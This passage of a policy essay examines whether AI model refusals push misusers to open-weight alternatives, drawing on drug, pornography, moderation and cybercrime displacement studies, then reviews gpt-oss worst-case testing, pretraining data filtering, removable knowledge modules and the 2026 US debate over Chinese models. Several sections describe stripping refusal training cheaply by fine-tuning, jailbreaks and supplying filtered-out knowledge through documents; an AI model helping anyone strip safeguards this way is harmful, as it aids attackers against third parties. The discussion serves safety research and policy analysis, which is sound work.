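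*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states to test whether the new pill caused the rise in heroin deaths. Before 2010, these deaths followed almost the same path in every state, but afterwards they grew most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Each percentage-point fall in misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. This effect would explain as much as 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues found that the new pill had no effect on the total number of overdose deaths.

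In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used a statistical test to find the month in which trends in oxycodone use and heroin deaths changed. Oxycodone use stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths started climbing in September. None of seven other opioids showed a similar downturn then, which makes it less likely that some other event was responsible. Heroin deaths rose most steeply in states that already had both heavy oxycodone use and an established heroin market. Evans and colleagues concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented.

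Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, dispute where OxyContin users went after the reformulation. The earlier researchers couldn't separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone, which people could still crush. Zhang and Guth separated them using records of every pain pill sold in the United States, which the Washington Post had obtained through a court order. They found that OxyContin never made up more than 35% of oxycodone by weight between 2006 and 2014. In cities where OxyContin misuse had been high, they roughly estimated that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost sales. Heroin deaths later rose most where generic pills had been common, and the increase wasn't statistically significant until 2012. When Zhang and Guth left generic pills out of their calculations, they reproduced the earlier result.

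All three studies found that the new pill didn't reduce deaths overall. Since nobody was monitoring the users, this means *d* × *a* in the displacement formula was about 1. If any of the blocked users stopped taking drugs, the substitutes must have been more deadly on average than crushed OxyContin. Heroin fits that description better than generic oxycodone.

Zhang and Guth's account is the more useful one for AI. Purdue restricted one product in a market where several other companies sold nearly the same thing, much as Anthropic does when Claude refuses a request that GPT-5.6 Terra or GLM-5.3 would complete. On this account, the new pill failed because it covered too little of the market, and it might have worked better if the makers of generic pills had done the same.

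Alpert and colleagues also cite a survey that asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded. A third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that group had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs. But the researchers recruited from treatment programmes, so they missed anyone who had quit without help, and threat reports from AI companies have a similar gap.

These studies mostly describe people who were already misusing opioids. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might also reduce the number of people who start, though the benefits would appear only later. Likewise, a refusal that sends an experienced hacker to DeepSeek could still deter a beginner who was only curious.

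### Age checks on pornography sites

Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. This case resembles AI more closely than the opioid case does, because one large provider withdrew while similar services with fewer controls remained easy to reach.

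Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches to measure the effect of age-verification laws, comparing states that had passed one with weighted combinations of states that hadn't. After three months, searches for the main site that complied were down 51%, searches for the main one that didn't were up 48.1%, and searches for VPN services were up 23.6%. The first two figures are percentages of different totals, so their similar size doesn't show that nearly everyone switched sites. A person can also search for a site without spending much time there.

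*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses better data, from a panel of about 550,000 internet users whose devices recorded their ordinary browsing, even through a VPN. Before the restrictions, these users split their time on the 25 most popular pornography sites about equally between sites that later complied and sites that didn't.

| What happened to the time people had spent on complying sites | Share |
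|---|---|
| They kept using those sites, mostly through a VPN | 59% |
| They moved to sites that ignored the law | 21% |
| They stopped visiting pornography sites | 21% |

So *d* was about 0.2 for all the time affected, and about 0.5 excluding the time that VPNs restored. The second figure may be the better guide to refusals, because a VPN can't get round them. But a blocked AI user can try a jailbreak or an older Claude model, and these may work about as well as a VPN does for Pornhub.

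Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues checked more than 200,000 other pornography sites and found no meaningful move to obscure ones. If AI users behave the same way, most people who leave Claude will choose a famous model such as DeepSeek rather than an altered version that refuses nothing. DeepSeek still refuses some openly malicious requests.

The panel covered only adults, although the laws are meant to protect children, and the software couldn't track private browsing. The results also cover only about two months after each block. They held steady over that time, but some people who stopped may have found another site later.

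### Banned communities on Reddit

Displacement can make a group both smaller and more extreme. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One, r/The_Donald, supported Donald Trump, and the other, r/Incels, was for men who blamed women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on their new sites, but the Trump supporters who moved also showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before.

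These bans would look successful to someone who counted only the members who left Reddit for good, but might seem to have backfired to someone who read only the new Trump site. In the formula, *d* was well below 1, but *a* may have been above 1 for the people who moved.

This is weak evidence that blocked AI users would become more dangerous. Members of an isolated forum can radicalise each other, but someone who runs Qwen at home usually does so alone. Users could still radicalise each other on forums where they share altered models and advice on using them. People who trade in abusive images already share both.

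### Street crime and criminal software

Research on street crime gives the displacement argument the least support. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular place, such as better locks, lighting or cameras. Of the 574 checks for displacement in those evaluations, 26% found it and 27% found the opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell in places or ways the measure hadn't targeted. Thirteen of the evaluations made it possible to compare the crime prevented with the crime moved elsewhere, and the amount moved was generally smaller.

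Later reviews of hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers on the few streets with the most crime, came to a similar conclusion. Braga and colleagues (2019) combined 65 studies and found that crime usually fell where the police concentrated and that the surrounding streets were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

One explanation is that much street crime depends on familiar places and easy opportunities. A thief who finds police on the usual corner has to learn another area, and may not know where the patrols end. But researchers mostly look for displacement nearby, so they could miss a thief who moves across the city or switches to fraud.

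Professional cybercriminals are more persistent. Since 2024 an international police campaign called Operation Endgame has been seizing the servers behind criminal software. Uren reports that several services soon came back. In May 2024 police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware on victims' computers, and it had reappeared by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six.

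Their customers moved too. Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords and other data, gained users as police took down its rivals. Police then disrupted it too, in November 2025. Newer alternatives were available, but the security company Proofpoint noted that criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around them. The takedowns also made criminals trust each other less, and some sellers became stricter about whom they dealt with.

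So a restriction can do some good even when nearly every customer finds a substitute. The size of the benefit is unknown, because Uren doesn't say how much time the criminals lost or how many attacks they abandoned. He compares the police work to mowing a lawn because it has to be repeated.

### What predicts displacement?

The cases differ in how badly people wanted what they lost, how similar the substitute was, and how hard it was to switch. The three middle columns below are rough judgements.

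| Restriction | Need | Closest substitute | Effort of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New OxyContin pill | Often addiction | Generic oxycodone, nearly identical | Low where other opioids were common | No fall in total deaths |
| Blocks on Pornhub | Habit | Rival sites, nearly identical | A few clicks | About a fifth of the affected time disappeared |
| Reddit bans | Attachment to a group | A new site with a smaller audience | Finding and joining it | Smaller groups, one more hostile |
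| Hot-spot policing | Often opportunism | Less familiar streets | Learning a new area | Less crime, often nearby as well |
| Malware takedowns | Income | Rival criminal services | Rebuilding an attack | Customers moved but lost time |

Displacement seems to depend heavily on how much people need what is restricted. Rival pornography sites were free and at least as easy to reach as another opioid, yet people gave up about half of the viewing they didn't continue through VPNs. The OxyContin users in treatment almost never gave up drugs. But the cases differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of need.

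The evidence on how easily people can get a substitute is stronger, because Evans and colleagues could compare states that faced the same restriction at the same time. Heroin deaths rose everywhere, but most steeply where heroin had been easy to find and oxycodone use was high. By the same reasoning, people should be more likely to switch to open-weight models because of Anthropic's filters if their company has already connected GLM-5.2 to its software than if it has never tried the model.

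People are also less likely to switch to a substitute that is dangerous to them. Alpert and colleagues point out that OxyContin users wouldn't necessarily turn to heroin, since buying and using an illegal drug carries its own risks. A hacker has less to fear from an open-weight model, which is legal to download in most places and can run where no provider keeps records. The danger falls on the hacker's victims, so it does little to discourage the hacker from switching.

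These predictors suggest that a casual abuser resembles a Pornhub visitor or an opportunistic thief. Many would probably give up, as the surge in Grok's sexualised images also suggests. Someone who makes a living from ransomware more closely resembles a customer of Rhadamanthys, and would probably switch models after losing some time. State agencies have a steady need and their own engineers, so they would probably lose the least.

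Gomes expects a similar split, in which supervised alternatives would keep more people on auditable services, but those set on avoiding oversight would still leave.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Harm reduction is a public health approach that accepts that people will take drugs and tries to make drug use safer, for instance by handing out clean needles. It works partly because drug users benefit from the safer option, so they have a reason to choose it. Most AI misuse, however, harms someone other than the user. A fraudster gains nothing from a model that refuses to write phishing emails, so releasing safer open-weight models would mainly help with users who mean no harm.

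The approach fits much better when the person asking is the one at risk. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together may take them whatever it answers. An accurate warning could save their life, while a refusal could send them to a worse source.

Hackers also have no clear equivalent of addiction. A person dependent on oxycodone becomes ill without an opioid, but a hacker whom Claude won't help can wait, choose an easier victim or write the code by hand, as all hackers did until a few years ago. This is a reason to expect less displacement than in the OxyContin case, at least among people who don't depend on hacking for their income.

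Other differences make AI harder to restrict. Drug users need a new supply every few days, and each delivery gives the police another chance to intervene, whereas an attacker has to download a model only once. Operation Endgame could disrupt Bumblebee a second time in May 2025 because the service needed servers. Police can still seize a server that an attacker rents to run GLM-5.3, but that would not remove the copies on other people's machines. Gomes's comparison with nuclear inspectors has the same weakness, since inspectors can weigh and count uranium but cannot track copies of a model that way.

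Suppliers also adapt to restrictions. Alpert and colleagues cite studies finding that American controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine raised prices only briefly, because producers switched to unregulated ingredients. Chinese developers have similarly kept releasing strong models despite American limits on the chips they can buy.

AI substitutes also improve much faster than drugs do. Generic oxycodone did not change between 2010 and 2014, but open-weight models can gain important new abilities within months. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) argued that limiting access to models that design toxic molecules would be worthwhile even if rogue actors could evade the limits by training their own, because fewer people could then cause harm. For many kinds of misuse, an attacker in 2026 can download a capable model instead of training one, so the same restriction would now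 stop fewer people.

Sytsma concludes that restrictions of this kind gain a limited amount of time. He recommends using it to build defences and to control the other things people need to turn an AI capability into harm, since those may stay scarce after the models become common. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* similarly argues that measures outside AI are probably even more important against chemical weapons. Even if a model that designs toxins is widely copied, anyone who wants to use a toxin still has to make it.

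## Can the open alternatives be made safer, or restricted too?

If blocked users move to open-weight models, developers can try to make those models safer, and governments can try to restrict them. American companies and officials have worked on both since 2025. A safer open-weight model can attract people who leave Claude or ChatGPT to save money or protect their data, but it is of little use to someone who left because of a refusal. Restrictions may slow the development of future open-weight models, but governments can't recall the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

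### Who would choose a safer open-weight model?

OpenAI tried to offer a safer open model in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had trained both to refuse unsafe requests.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained the gpt-oss release in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), saying that customers needed to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) adds that some organisations can't afford closed models, and that open models made in the United States help "expand democratic AI rails". heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* interprets the release as a response to Chinese competition in particular.

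People leave closed models for other reasons too, and a safer open-weight model would suit some of them much better than others. The right-hand column is a rough judgement.

| Reason for leaving a closed model | Would a safer open-weight model do instead? |
|---|---|
| Price | Yes, if it is cheap and capable enough |
| Privacy | Yes, if the user can run it privately |
| Fear of losing access | Yes, because a downloaded copy stays available |
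| Refusal of legitimate security work | Only if it refuses such work less often |
| Refusal of a harmful request | No, unless the user can remove the safeguards |

gpt-oss suits the first three groups. The larger model runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, so a clinic that can't send patient records to another company could run one in its own office. The clinic has no reason to mind that the model won't help with ransomware. A ransomware gang does mind, and can download GLM-5.3, which refused nothing in the *CyberDualEval* tests.

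A safer model would therefore mostly attract people who weren't going to misuse AI anyway, though there seem to be a lot of them. A joint investigation by two US House committees (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving American companies to Chinese open-weight models. If those companies chose a better-tested American model, they might have fewer accidents, and Chinese developers would lose some business.

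Attackers can download such a model too. If it is the best open-weight model for their purpose and they can remove its safeguards, publishing it raises *a*, the relative harm of a displaced attempt.

### How dangerous could gpt-oss become?

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss-120b in July 2025 because of safety concerns, according to heise online. Before publishing the weights, it tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own methods.

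They first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. With a little adjustment, this training left its general abilities intact.

Researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For hacking, they used puzzles from security competitions. The ordinary gpt-oss had scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. The altered version did better than human experts on that test, but was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

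OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 at hacking.

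OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that attackers could not bring gpt-oss up to the High threshold, and that on most biology tests some other open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues gave malicious training to gpt-oss but not to the Chinese models they compared it with, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download.

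OpenAI was judging its own product, though three independent groups of experts reviewed the method. The bigger problem is that gpt-oss, tested with its safeguards removed, passed because its abilities were limited. A developer that ran the same test on a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 might well have to keep the weights private. This makes it hard to publish an open-weight model that is both safe by OpenAI's standard and strong enough to compete with the best Chinese ones.

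### Has gpt-oss drawn users away from Chinese models?

gpt-oss-120b became popular, but it didn't stop the growth of its Chinese rivals, which handled most of OpenRouter's traffic by the summer of 2026. The House investigators concluded in November that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replaced gpt-oss quickly. In August 2026 it was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate its new chip, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. That is weak evidence, because engineers often keep an old model as a standard for comparison.

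Several American developers publish open-weight models, including Nvidia, Google, the Allen Institute for AI, Thinking Machines and Reflection. Amazon's Ergo now ranks close to the best Chinese models, so the House investigators' conclusion may already be out of date. Reflection's Beam has fairly strict refusals.

American developers may be able to compete on price. Taboga notes that Moonshot priced Kimi K3 as a frontier product, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An American competitor could undercut Kimi K3's prices more easily than GLM-5.2's, which are much lower, though xAI's closed Grok 4.5 is already about as cheap to run as GLM-5.2.

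### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so attackers can undo the training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that removed the refusals from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. The House investigators estimated that doing the same to Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material.

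*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Before training, a program searched the text for terms linked to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

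The filtered models did badly on questions about potentially dangerous biology, but they did as well as unfiltered models on everything else O'Brien and colleagues tested. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material through further training. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

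That is a large improvement, though 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training text. A state laboratory could collect more, but a lone attacker would find it harder to assemble that much specialised text and train on it.

The filtered models could still use the missing information if someone gave it to them in a document, for instance through a search tool, and no amount of filtering can prevent this. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. Filtering still forces the attacker to find the right documents, which may be difficult for a novice who doesn't know what to look for.

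OpenAI had less success with milder filtering, which removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. After removing the refusals from both models, they found no clear difference in biology performance. A model can presumably still learn most of a subject from half the data, which may be why *Deep Ignorance* got a better result by removing nearly all the relevant data.

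Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models, the largest of which had 1.8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but consider it safer than relying on safeguards added after training.

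Evidence from one model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text is less encouraging. The developers of the model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on those genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the filter may still have helped.

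Filtering also works better for some things than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it can remove a model's knowledge of a whole field of science or engineering, but not a simple tendency such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful questions. They leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. A model needs to understand how a flaw works to repair it, and much of that knowledge is ordinary programming.

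This limitation is serious because most of the evidence that open-weight models help attackers concerns hacking. A model that knew nothing about attacks would also have been useless to Hugging Face's investigators.

### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering a model's training data withholds the removed knowledge from every user, including a vaccine laboratory with good reason to ask about viruses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a method called GRAM to address this problem. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, a research company that collaborated with Anthropic.

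GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model is trained on virology text, the whole network can help predict the next word, but training mostly changes only the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete. An open-weight developer could publish the model without the module and keep a complete version for vetted users.

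The researchers first tried the method on children's stories and then on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and performance on general text stayed close to normal. A developer can keep or delete each of the four modules separately, so one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model.

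Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the deleted knowledge with further training. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. But when they tested a method meant to make a finished model forget a subject, the model quickly recovered almost everything.

GRAM may also work better than filtering on poorly labeled data. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training text, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did. This could matter a great deal in practice, because a developer working with trillions of words from the internet will never label them all correctly.

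The method is far from ready for use in a product. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, or 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, which may be a poor guide to whether a model can help someone break into a network. Compared with normal models of the same size, larger models lost more knowledge of the deleted subject, but they still retained more of it than smaller ones did. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

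AE Studio has publicised a more ambitious plan, for the United States to build the world's most capable open-weight model, remove its dangerous abilities before release, and "make Beijing's giveaways second-best". Such a model could win over companies that now use Kimi to save money, but not someone who wants help with a virus, because a second-best model with virology knowledge is more useful to them than the best model without it. Removing the dangerous abilities would keep the American release from making the danger much worse, but *a* would fall only if other developers of strong open-weight models removed them too.

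### The July 2026 debate over Chinese models

American officials were already considering restrictions on Chinese models when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model's strong results made the question urgent. Two weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that some people thought the government was likely to stop American companies from using Chinese models.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the ideas that officials floated: using emergency economic powers to limit transactions involving Chinese models, banning the models from government systems, requiring companies to disclose that they use them, and applying export controls to what American companies get from abroad. The administration justified action partly by accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and Nathan Lambert thought Fable had come out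 too late to have much effect on Kimi K3.

Technology companies objected in an open letter organised by Microsoft and dated 24 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had 179 signatories at first and 235 by 2 August. The companies argued that closed models are "not inherently safe" because attackers can breach or misuse them, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. With open weights, by contrast, outside researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. Many signatories profit from open-weight models. Nvidia sells the processors that run them, and Amazon hosts them for customers.

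OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic didn't sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought powerful open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones, but he argued that banning American companies from using them would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

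Amodei also disputed the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He expected the opposite in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Neither side had data that could settle the question, and Amodei wanted to answer it by testing models before release.

### What would a ban do?

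Amodei's argument against a ban is strong when applied to serious attackers. In late September and early October, an intruder broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House investigators, the intruder used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A law against American businesses using DeepSeek wouldn't have prevented the break-ins.

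The argument is weaker against a broader ban that also stopped American hosting companies from offering Chinese models. Someone without suitable hardware would have to rent servers or find a foreign host. Some would probably give up, since small obstacles deter many casual users. Others would switch to hosts whose records American investigators can't easily obtain. A broad ban could therefore mean fewer attackers use these models, but make the rest harder to catch.

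Either kind of ban would hurt legitimate users such as Hugging Face's security team. It would also be hard to enforce, because companies can alter and rename an open-weight model, and customers can't easily tell which model a product uses.

The models would also remain available in other countries. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes China's campaign to promote open-source AI abroad as an "international public good", especially in developing countries.

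The House investigators worried mainly about American dependence on Chinese technology. They compared the spread of Chinese models to the spread of Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. A ban might reduce that dependence and give American open-weight developers more customers, even if it did nothing to stop criminals.

Congress has also considered whether restrictions on American models are part of the problem. A committee aide quoted in a report that Slashdot reposted said the committee was investigating whether companies and defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If so, banning the Chinese models without offering a replacement would leave those defenders worse off.

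### Testing every capable model

Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. The tests would cover hacking, biology and the risk that a model acts against its users' or developers' intentions. Just Security similarly argues that the United States should let companies sell or offer a model only if it passes safety tests. China already requires developers to get government approval before they offer a model to the public, though its checks focus on content, including political content.

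Proposals differ on who should run the tests. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested an industry body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI supervise a network of approved auditors. Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency might be best.

Testing Chinese models is feasible, since the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. But neither body had the power to stop the release, which went ahead on 27 July despite the weak safeguards they had found.

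A law could bar a model that failed testing from the American market, but it couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing the weights elsewhere. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too. The threat of losing American customers could also have some influence on foreign developers. According to the House investigators, new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the developers evidently hope to earn money from commercial use.

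Regulators would also have to decide what an open-weight model must do to pass. Testing it with its safeguards on would show little about what attackers could do with it. If regulators removed the safeguards first, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss, the most capable open-weight models might all fail, and the testing rule would in effect ban publishing them.

Toh and Jain would accept that outcome. They propose three levels of access, with open weights for educational models, tighter controls on more capable ones, and no public weights at the frontier. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors. It would prefer rules based on a model's capabilities and risks instead of on openness alone. If GRAM or filtering works at a larger scale, some capable open-weight models might pass a test of those risks even after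 attackers had tried to alter them.

Just Security also suggests that regulators could withdraw a model from the market if later testing revealed a flaw. That would work only for hosted services, so the timing of tests matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### Restricting chips and copying instead

By the autumn, the American government was focusing on what Chinese developers need to build new models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of 15 October, it hadn't imposed a general ban or put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. American companies need a licence to export many goods to companies on that list. Z.ai was already on it for other reasons, but Americans could still download GLM-5.2. Zhou describes a combination of limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and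 support for American open-weight models.

In his July post, Amodei asked for stronger controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Just Security calls Anthropic's position an indirect way of eliminating its open-weight competitors. Anthropic would benefit if Chinese developers fell behind, but Amodei explicitly rejected a blanket ban on open-weight models.

In October, Anthropic also acted on its own by stopping users from editing the record of a conversation with Claude. Zhou says this makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning to train another model.

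On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Until then, a company that couldn't buy the chips could rent access to them in another country. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the chip rule and American labs' measures against distillation together threatened methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

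The House investigators published their recommendations four days after the rule. They put building an American alternative first and finding out where Chinese models are already in use second. They also called for sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation and working with allies on lasting rules.

If the new controls work, future Chinese models will be further behind the frontier, and *a* will fall for attackers who need the latest abilities. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, warns that export controls can help only if they are applied at the right points. The November rule may affect which models Chinese developers can train in 2027, but not the ones they have already published.
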